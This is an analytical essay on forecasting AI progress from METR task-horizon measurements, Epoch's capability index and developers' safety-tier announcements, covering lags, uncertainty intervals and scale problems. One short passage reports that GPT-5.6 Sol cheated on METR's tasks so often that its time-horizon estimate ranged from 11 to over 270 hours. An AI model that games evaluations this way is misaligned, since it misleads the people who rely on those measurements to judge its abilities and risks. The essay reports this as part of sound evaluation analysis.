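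It is also unclear what a very long horizon means. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it up, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra points out that most projects lasting months or years can be split, at least partly, and that companies do split them among teams. If the pieces are short enough, an AI with an 80-hour horizon might be able to make progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. Cotra doubts that this would fully succeed, since dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. But it could work for many software projects, in which case going from a one-month to a one-year horizon would matter less than it appears to.

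### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark index avoids human timing altogether. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) uses item-response modelling, which psychologists developed for exams in which different people answer different questions. In its usual form, the model is:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the capability of the AI model and D is the difficulty of the test. The number a sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best match all the available scores at once. Nobody has to say in advance which tests are hard, because a test counts as hard if models that do well on other tests do badly on it.

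An invented example shows how this works when two models have never taken the same test. Model A scores 50% on an easy test, and model B scores 50% on a hard one. Model C has taken both, scoring 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. Its odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1 on the easy test and 1 to 4 on the hard one, a 16-fold difference. If both tests separate models equally sharply, the same difference applies to model B. Its odds on the hard test are even, so on the easy test they should be 16 to 1, or a score of 94%. Model A scored 50% on that test, so B is much more capable, even though the two models' actual scores are equal.

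A single benchmark stops separating models once they score close to 100%, and scores on its replacement start low again. An index that combines several benchmarks can continue through the change as long as some models have been tested on both the old benchmark and the new one. It is also less affected when one company trains its models heavily for one test.

The zero point of the ECI scale and the size of a point are arbitrary, so a ten-point gain doesn't correspond to any particular piece of work that a model can now do. METR's curve has nearly the same form as the item-response formula, but METR bases a task's difficulty on the time people need to do it, so it can report results in hours.

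An index also summarises a model in one number. This is partly justified, since models in the 2025 METR data tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. But a model that improves only at mathematics will still gain points on an index with many mathematics tests, and a forecaster interested in automated research could easily read too much into the gain.

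### Whether the trend describes real work

Kwa and colleagues suspected that their tasks were neater than real jobs, so they rated the longer ones for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on neater ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both groups. This gives some support to the trend, but all the tasks came from test suites with automatic marking.

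Companies can see how agents perform on work that they want done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. The success rates below, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), are for research tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
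|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI concluded humans are "still central to AI development".

A doubling in seven months is rapid progress, but these rates are far below what METR's chart would suggest, since a model with a 50% horizon of a working week should complete most three-hour tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from this gap that the charts badly mislead people about current ability and future growth. METR has not measured every model the companies use, so Naam relies on estimates that convert a model's ECI score into a METR horizon. At 80% success, these estimates are 33 times the horizon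 Naam derives from OpenAI's data and 41 times the horizon derived from Google's. For the most capable models available on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's.

OpenAI's published rates roughly support the 12-minute figure. Applying METR's curve to the October figures, with the two task groups placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The March figures give 50 minutes and 13 minutes. So the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The calculation is crude because a line always fits two points perfectly and 16 minutes is far outside the range OpenAI reported. Still, it suggests that the argument that progress is slow depends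 heavily on Naam's choice of the 80% horizon.

Naam's critics have questioned whether ECI is the right index for estimating task horizons. Horizons grow by multiplication, so a small error in an index score becomes a large error in hours, especially for models beyond the range where METR has good measurements. This objection seems stronger against the 133-fold gap than against the 33-fold one. Thirty-three times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours, which is plausible given METR's direct result for GPT-6 Astra. That result, a 50% horizon of a working week, would imply an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours if the usual ratio of four to six between the two horizons holds.

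Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. That could explain why the best models on an index look so much better than OpenAI's agents, but not the 33-fold gap, which comes from comparing OpenAI's models with its own data. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside the company can check whether its agents do better on everyday research.

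Some of the delegated tasks may also be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that is actually in someone else's system, or to improve results with an idea that doesn't work. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, but a company's daily work contains plenty of them. Even a few would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to complete 80% overall. On the Opus 4.6 curve above, success reaches 94% only for tasks of about 7 minutes, compared with 70 minutes for 80%, so the model's 80% horizon would look ten times shorter than it is. The 50% horizon would fall much less, from 12 hours to 6.6. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of Naam's gap at 80%, but they would leave most of the gap at 50% unexplained, where the estimates are about two hours from OpenAI's data and forty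 from METR's.

Researchers also choose which tasks to give an agent, and they probably give it harder ones as they come to trust it. Success rates would then rise more slowly than ability. But researchers could also keep the tasks they expect an agent to get wrong, which would make success rates overstate its ability. It is hard to say which effect is larger without knowing which tasks they kept.

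The difference in how METR and OpenAI count human time may matter more than any of these. If OpenAI's figures are for its own researchers, they describe people who know the code well. METR's figures are for newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long in METR's own experiment. Measured METR's way, OpenAI's 2.2 hours would become 11 to 40 hours. Kwa and colleagues found this pattern on METR's internal code, where agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. The chart could therefore be accurate about what it measures but still a poor guide to replacing OpenAI's staff.

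A fixed gap affects timelines less than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, a forecaster who fully accepted Naam's figure would expect a given real-world horizon 18 months later. Slower growth in real-world horizons would have a much bigger effect because the delay would keep increasing, and Naam argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI could test how much of the gap comes from impossible tasks by asking its researchers to attempt a sample of the tasks its agents failed.

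## How soon each signal arrives

Safety tier designations are sometimes the earliest public sign of a new capability, because a developer can test a model long before releasing it. But companies often wait until launch day to announce a tier, and METR has sometimes published a model's task horizon on launch day too. Which signal comes first depends on how long the developer and METR each take to publish their results.

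### Three parts of the delay

After training produces a capability, public news of it is delayed while someone tests the model, decides what the results mean, and publishes them.

The developer controls all three parts of the delay before a designation: testing the model, judging the results and telling the public. Staff can test a model before it is finished, so the first part can be short, although a capability may exist for weeks before anyone looks for it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, gives unusually exact times for the other two. Tests "over the past few days" had shown large gains in coding and cybersecurity in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it told the public the next day.

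Companies usually take longer to publish. Anthropic decided on ASL-3 protections while preparing to launch Claude Opus 4, but announced them at the launch. If a company waits for the launch, its announcement is delayed until the launch is ready, even if the tests and the decision were quick.

Much of the delay in estimating a task horizon comes before and during the test. METR can test some models before release, by agreement with the developer, but has to wait until others are public. An evaluation then takes at least one to two weeks. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs should in theory finish in about a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to review suspicious successes. METR then decides whether it can stand behind the estimate.

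METR publishes horizons only for public models, so finishing a test early doesn't always help outsiders. Its written observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, made on 23 September 2026, came out 47 days later, when the model was released on 9 November. By then they were out of date, because four days earlier METR had published a fuller assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information and covered an early version of the same model.

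### Dates and lags

The table below compares seven models. It lists a designation only if the developer had not announced that tier for an earlier model. METR's dates come from its update log, except the one for GPT-6 Astra, which is the date of its November results.

| Model | Release | First designation at a new tier | METR horizon published | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 (ASL-3) | Not in the log | Unknown |
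| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | – | 6 Aug 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | – | 4 Feb 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | – | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | – | 15 Apr 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 | – | 8 May 2026 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sept 2026 | 7 Aug 2026 (could not rule out Critical); 1 Sept 2026 (Critical) | 20 Nov 2026 | 78 |

Excluding GPT-5 and Opus 4, the median lag is 55 days. The 15-day lag for Opus 4.6 is about the shortest that METR's procedure allows if testing starts on release day, which leaves about six weeks of the median lag to explain. METR mentions its limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, but it doesn't break the time down for each model.

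The lag disappears when METR gets access early enough. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5, and the horizon estimate was ready at launch. The log entry is dated a day before the launch, probably because staff prepared it in advance. METR also logged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025, the day OpenAI released it. As a condition of access to that model, METR had to let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve its text.

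Early access doesn't guarantee a prompt result, though. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. But METR took another 31 days to publish a time horizon, and the figure was for an early version of the model.

The lag for Claude Opus 4 is less certain because the log has no entry for it. METR's progress report lists it among the models evaluated by August 2025, so the lag could be anything up to about three months. A forum user, tdko, gives the model's horizon as 80 minutes in *tdko's shortform*.

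These lags also leave out models that METR never measured. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without horizons. A forecaster estimating the wait for the next big release's horizon would have to allow for the chance that METR never publishes one.

A two-month lag does little harm to a timeline forecast, because forecasts of automated research have ranges of years or decades. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's doubling time for models since 2023 as about 129 days. At that rate, the best time horizon grows by about a third in 55 days. The lag matters much more to someone who has to decide on launch day whether a model needs extra safeguards.

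### The gap after May 2026

METR's log entry for Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 was still the latest when Metavert checked on 6 October. METR published its next broad set of results on 20 November, 196 days after the May entry. OpenAI made its first Critical designation 116 days into that gap, when there was no current task horizon to compare it with.

The gap had several likely causes. According to the May entry, the existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and METR needed longer ones. METR started a run on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. R&D World reports that the estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR (2026) published its account of the evaluation on 26 June without endorsing any of these figures.

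METR published other work during the gap. On 19 May, it released a risk report, which Metavert summarises, covering mid-February to mid-March. METR estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and that companies' best internal models probably had one of 16 hours or more. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September, the same date as Anthropic's system card for the model.

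Other groups evaluated Astra more quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, dated its index result 9 September, six days after the release. Astra scored 53, six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol and the same as Claude Fable 5.1. It also set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. An index can be this fast because its tests already exist, so nobody has to measure how long people take on new ones.

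An index score can also be used to estimate a model's time horizon before METR has measured it. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) estimated a horizon of 16 hours from the relationship between benchmark scores and METR horizons in earlier models. METR's own estimate, 31 days later, was 17.4 hours. The two estimates are close, but METR's 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so a much worse estimate would also have fallen inside it.

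The trend itself could fill some of the gap too. Astra came out 149 days after Mythos Preview. With a doubling time of 129 days, the horizon should have grown by a factor of 2^(149 ÷ 129), or about 2.2, over that period:

17.4 hours × 2.2 ≈ 39 hours

This estimate is very close to the working week that METR later reported for Astra. The match is partly luck, since the same calculation from the ends of the Mythos interval gives 19 and 123 hours, and METR had changed its tasks by November. Still, a forecaster in September had some basis for an estimate. The missing measurement would have been most useful if progress had departed from the trend, because extrapolation can't detect a departure.

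### Whether developers' early access puts designations ahead

Astra best supports the view that designations come first because developers see models first. OpenAI's notice on 7 August came 27 days before the release, 33 days before the Artificial Analysis result and 105 days before METR's time-horizon estimate. Only OpenAI and its testing partners could have measured the model in early August.

Most of the 105 days had little to do with early access, however, because 78 of them passed between Astra's release and METR's publication. If METR had published on launch day, as it did with GPT-5, the designation would have led by 27 days. Even that lead was partly an effect of the designation itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Without the cybersecurity concern, Astra might have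 come out sooner, and independent tests would have followed sooner too.

The lead is even shorter if one counts from OpenAI's finding that Astra met the Critical threshold. On 7 August, the company had only failed to rule out that level. On 1 September, 25 days later, it announced that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) came out with the model on 3 September, so the finding was public for two days before the release began. OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations, and to other users a few days later.

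METR's May risk report allows a rough estimate of how much time developers gain by seeing models first. Going from a public horizon of 12 hours to an internal one of 16 takes 0.42 doublings, or about 54 days at 129 days per doubling. The true head start was probably longer, since METR put the internal figure at 16 hours "or more". A company that tested its internal models constantly and published at once could therefore report results about two months before independent measurements of public models, plus whatever time the outside testers needed.

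Companies have seldom used that advantage. Anthropic gave no separate advance notice of the Opus 4 designation. METR's independent report on GPT-5.6 Sol even seems to have come out before OpenAI's designation. METR published on 26 June, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which treats the model as High for cybersecurity and biology, is dated 9 July. METR's report contained no usable horizon, but it did contain a good deal of other information about the model.

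An unreleased model may also have no public designation. OpenAI doesn't have to add safeguards to a High model until release, so it could use one internally for months before outsiders learned its tier. This matters for timelines because a model can speed up AI research without being released.

Precautionary designations cause a different problem, because a company may designate a model before it has the dangerous capability, and the signal is then a false alarm. Astra's precautionary notice became a finding within a month. Anthropic never announced when, or whether, Opus 4 crossed its threshold, so the delay can't be measured, and a forecaster who recorded May 2025 as the month when AI gained that capability would be guessing.

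In one area close to the timeline milestones, a measurement came before the designation. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that progress had roughly doubled. The next day, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

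Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Anthropic could reasonably disagree, because the estimate is very uncertain and the threshold requires a full doubling. But the disagreement shows how the middle part of the delay, from test to decision, can grow when a threshold depends on judgement. The final part can be permanent, as outsiders may never see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers.

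### Prompt reporting and advance warning

Forecasters want to learn quickly about capabilities that already exist and to predict ones that don't yet, and a signal can be good for one purpose and poor for the other. OpenAI's August notice promptly told people about a model the company already had, but it didn't indicate when AI would be able to automate research, or even when Astra would be released. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI still declined to give a time frame on 1 September, two days before the release.

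A trend can give a date, provided that it continues:

date = t₀ + T × log₂(H ÷ h₀)

Here h₀ is the horizon of a model released at date t₀, T is the doubling time, and H is the horizon of interest. Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026. A working year of 2,000 hours, roughly the horizon Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder might need, is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings away. Models would reach it in about May 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in December 2029 at the older rate of seven months.

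METR's publication lag doesn't shift these dates, because METR plots each horizon against the model's release date, even when it publishes the result 78 days later. But the lag misleads forecasters if progress changes speed, because they keep using the old doubling time until new results appear.

This has already led to bad forecasts. Cotra noted in March 2026 that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a best horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had a measured horizon of 17.4 hours in April. A forecaster who trusted the long-run trend would have expected models to reach about that level some eight months later than they did.

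Forecasts were even further off for how well models do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon for this kind of work at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough because Astra nearly saturated their tests, but even the bottom of their wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028. If their central estimate is right, the forecast was about three years too late.

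It takes longer to notice a change in a trend than to measure one model, because a single good result may be noise. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses an example from OpenAI's data. OpenAI measured how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed sample of its own code after pretraining, the first stage of training. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and then by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Outsiders saw this only in November, nine months after the change, while OpenAI's staff could see each result as it came in. The published data included an unreleased internal model, so early access can help with trends as much as with designations if a company is willing to share its data.

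Tiers don't provide a rate in the same way, even when a company has announced several. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated Astra as Critical about seven months later, in September. In biology, its models were approaching High in June 2025, and GPT-5.6 was still at High in July 2026. AI may have improved faster at cybersecurity, or the two cybersecurity levels may be closer together than the two in biology. Nobody has measured the distance between levels, so we can't tell which from the dates. Critical is also the highest level, so there is no further cybersecurity tier to forecast.

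Developers can still give advance warning by adding a prediction. OpenAI described its preparations in June 2025, before it had a High-capability model in biology, and Anthropic warned about the successors to Claude Sonnet 3.7 before it activated ASL-3. Both companies could see how quickly their newest models were improving. Such warnings would be more useful to forecasters if they included a probability and a date, which would also let forecasters check later whether the company had been right.

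## How small a difference each signal can show

Even on the day a company announces a designation, a forecaster learns little about how capable the model is, because the announcement only shows whether the model is at the tier. Task horizons are reported in much finer units, since METR gives them in hours and minutes, but for recent models the uncertainty is so large that most of that precision is false.

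### A designation carries at most one bit

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. The unit is the bit, which is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If a listener thinks "yes" has probability p, the average information in the answer is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is exactly 1 bit when p is 50%, and lower for every other value. Suppose forecasters think it 90% likely that a company will put its next model at a certain tier. If the company does, they learn log₂(1 ÷ 0.9), or 0.15 bits. If it doesn't, they learn log₂(1 ÷ 0.1), or 3.32 bits, but they expect that only one time in ten. On average they learn:

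0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits

When Anthropic announced ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, anyone who knew that the company had already decided to protect its next top model was in roughly this position.

The entropy is also an upper limit on how much the answer can reveal about anything else, including timelines, and it usually reveals much less. In the invented example above, the news was 90% likely if automation was near and 75% likely if it was far, which gives an entropy of about 0.75 bits. Someone who already knew whether automation was near would still have 0.73 bits of uncertainty, on average, about whether the news would appear. The news therefore provides only the difference, about 0.02 bits, as information about the timeline.

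Adding tiers slowly raises the maximum information a designation can carry. OpenAI's framework allows three results in each category (below High, High and Critical), so a result carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The date of an announcement can add more. If a company's first Critical designation had been equally likely to come in any of 16 months, learning the month would give a forecaster 4 bits, though some of that information would be about the company's release schedule and caution.

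### Tenfold growth without a new tier

Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and had not announced a higher tier by the time it unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Over those eleven months, METR's estimates for Anthropic's leading models rose about tenfold.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width of interval, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.7 hours | 1 to 2.8 hours | 1.6 |
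| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 |

The two records don't contradict each other, because the tiers concerned weapons and the horizons concern software. But a forecaster who followed only the tiers would have missed more than three doublings of the horizon.

The horizon estimates in the table have also become coarse. At 129 days per doubling, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 15 months of progress, and it contains the estimates for both Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so it is safer to treat the Mythos result as "at least 16 hours".

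### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. The suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take more than about 30 hours. Opus 4.6 could already do many of the hardest tasks.

A small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. On the curve worked out earlier for Opus 4.6, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.41, the same as a drop from 60% to 50% success. So if the model's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60%, its horizon would be 24 hours.

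Chance alone can produce an error of that size. If METR had only the 31 long tasks, and the model succeeded on about half, the standard error of the success rate would be √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 31), or 9 percentage points. That is equivalent to nearly one doubling of the time horizon, so a 95% interval would extend by a factor of more than three in each direction. METR's actual calculation also uses the shorter tasks, which help rule out low values, but the suite has nothing that does the same for high values. The top of the Opus 4.6 interval is therefore 5.5 times the estimate, while the bottom is less than half of it.

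METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours, and that adding or removing a single task might have made it 8 or 20 hours. The 12-hour figure reflects a correction to the fitting procedure, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less (METR, 2026). Other reasonable curves would lower the recent horizons by up to 35%.

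Running each task six times adds little information, because a model that succeeds or fails once usually does the same on later attempts. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen calculated that, if the runs were independent, a model would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks. It actually did so on 83%. METR would therefore learn more by adding tasks than by adding runs.

The shape of the curve can make a better model look worse. Lewis (2026) reports in *General capability* that editing the data to turn Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks into successes lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, its position and its steepness, and perfect results on short tasks make it steeper, so it drops below 50% earlier. For the same reason, METR (2026) warns that its 80% horizons are not fully independent of its 50% horizons. A model that improves only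 on tasks it rarely completes can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

METR can be fairly confident that one model has a longer time horizon than another, even when their intervals overlap and neither horizon is known precisely. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs, so they mostly reflect how much the estimates might change with other tasks. But METR tests both models on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises both estimates.

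### The January 2026 change of tasks

When METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of long tasks rose from 14 to 31, though most still had only estimated human completion times. The extra tasks narrowed the uncertainty intervals. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

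The estimates themselves changed a good deal, and in different directions.

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Older models' scores fell and newer models' scores rose, so the trend line became steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, in which case the two suites measure slightly different things.

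The old interval for the doubling time ran from 129 to 211 days, so 131 days is only just inside it. METR calculated that interval as if all the tasks might change. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two suites share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications. Because two-thirds of the tasks stayed the same, a move to the edge of the interval is more worrying than it would be if METR had replaced them all.

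METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. When it ran some models on the old tasks with both systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes on the old software to 164 on the new, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the software.

### Why the growth rate is firmer than the points

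An error that affects every model equally shifts METR's line without tilting it, so the doubling time can be fairly accurate even when every horizon is wrong. If each true horizon is c times the published one, then on the logarithmic chart:

log(c × h) = log c + log h

The whole line moves up by log c without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler used METR's data to test how much errors in the human times matter. People differ a lot in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between them would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date of any given horizon by only about five months at the recent rate. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the models' intervals by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every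 version of the analysis.

Errors that differ randomly from model to model don't cancel in this way, but they partly average out. The standard error of the slope is roughly:

σ ÷ (√n × s)

The standard error of the growth rate is σ ÷ (s√n), where σ is the typical error in one model's horizon, in doublings, n is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of their release dates. For 12 models released evenly over three years, each typically wrong by a factor of two (one doubling), s is about 0.94 years and the standard error is 1 ÷ (3.46 × 0.94), or 0.31 doublings a year. A doubling time of 131 days is 2.8 doublings a year. One standard error either way gives a range of 118 to 147 days, which is narrow considering how poor the individual measurements are.

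Neither argument covers errors that grow with task length, because those change the slope of the trend line. One of the two task suites, before or after the January change, had an error of this kind. The change shortened the doubling time by 21%, more than twice the largest effect in ErnestScribbler's check. So the choice of tasks seems to matter more than the accuracy of the human times, unless METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger contractors.

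Even a well-established past growth rate doesn't determine future growth. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

METR's chart gives the same height to every doubling, but the flat stretch that Fithian and Nguyen found between 2 and 30 minutes means that some doublings take less improvement than others. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their model is:

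log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The number α is the AI's ability, β is a slope that all the AIs share, t is the human time, and f is the flexible curve that replaces METR's straight line. Horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed most, and some of them moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores α without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996) more closely than their own recalculated horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of how long a task a model can do. The difference could matter for tasks longer than 30 hours, where nobody knows the shape of f. If f is flat between one week and ten weeks, a slight improvement in ability would show up on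 the chart as a tenfold increase in horizon.

Lewis objects more generally that AI capability has no interval scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps are equal amounts of the thing being measured. A pupil who gets six answers right out of ten is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better. Scores can be used to rank ability as long as they tend to rise with it, but the gaps between scores show the size of differences in ability only if the score follows the measured skill almost like a law of nature, and if that skill is almost the same as the ability people care about.

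Lewis applies this to the horizons of two Claude models. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes after the correction and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, a gain of 426. If capability were proportional to minutes, the roughly ten weeks between those releases would have brought more progress than all the previous history of AI. Lewis thinks a logarithmic scale fits ordinary impressions better, partly because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. On that scale the step is 1.3 doublings, but Lewis doesn't claim this is the true size either.

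The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar problem. Under its logistic formula, a rise from 50% to 73% on a test equals a rise from 73% to 88%. Under a straight-line formula, the first rise would be 1.5 times as large as the second, and Lewis notes that the two formulas fit the benchmark data equally well. An index can also miss differences. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but Astra averaged 17 points less than Fable on the real tasks. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

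Lewis also doubts that the index and METR's horizons confirm each other, though both show progress speeding up in 2024. At about that time, new benchmarks tested reasoning and separated models more sharply, and the leading models moved from METR's very short tasks to its longer ones. Both changes could make steady progress look faster. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would look much the same, but forecasters should not count the two trends as independent evidence.

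The claim that the best horizon doubled in a certain number of months is about tasks and hours, so it can be true whether or not capability has a scale. The scale affects a timeline forecast when someone extrapolates the trend, because a line that is straight on one axis is curved on another. Opus 4 had a horizon of 101 minutes in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes in February 2026. If the horizon kept growing by the same number of minutes each month, models would reach a working month of 167 hours after almost 11 more years, but if it kept doubling at the same rate, they would get there in about 11 months.

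METR found that exponential growth fitted its results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than linear growth did, so a forecaster has good reason to reject the 11-year answer. But Moss's four curves show that the data aren't enough to choose among the less extreme options. Lewis's argument is therefore strongest against forecasts that extrapolate far beyond the longest tasks anyone has measured.

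Part of the objection doesn't apply to safety tiers, because they only rank models. OpenAI defines Critical as more dangerous than High but doesn't say by how much. A tier can also describe an ability that matters in its own right, such as fully automating AI research, and Lewis recommends asking about specific abilities like this rather than arguing about capability in general.

The rest of the objection applies fully to tiers. A company that uses virology questions to judge whether a novice could make a weapon is also inferring one ability from another. Tiers are ordered only within one company's policy and one category of risk, since nobody has established whether Anthropic's CB-1 is a higher or lower bar than OpenAI's High level for biology. Lewis observes that a test with a strict pass mark gives only one bit per result. Thirty such tests of increasing difficulty would still rank models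 quite finely, but a risk policy usually has two or three levels.

### Saturation and the top tier

Both kinds of signal can reach a ceiling and stop showing improvement. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, is a typical saturated benchmark. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can hardly rise further, and the remaining differences may be noise.

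METR's suite saturates differently, because the estimate can keep rising while the interval around it widens until it no longer separates one model from the next. METR can fix this by adding longer tasks, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that, at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. METR typically uses about four attempts per task, which would raise the cost to $32,000. It added much longer tasks in November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues still warn in their title that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

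A careful reader can tell that a test is failing when scores bunch near 93% or an interval reaches 66 hours. A policy's top tier gives no such warning, because the label "Critical" stays the same however capable the model is. Now that OpenAI has designated one model as Critical for cybersecurity, forecasters may be 99% sure that its next flagship will get the same label, in which case the announcement would carry only 0.08 bits of information on average.

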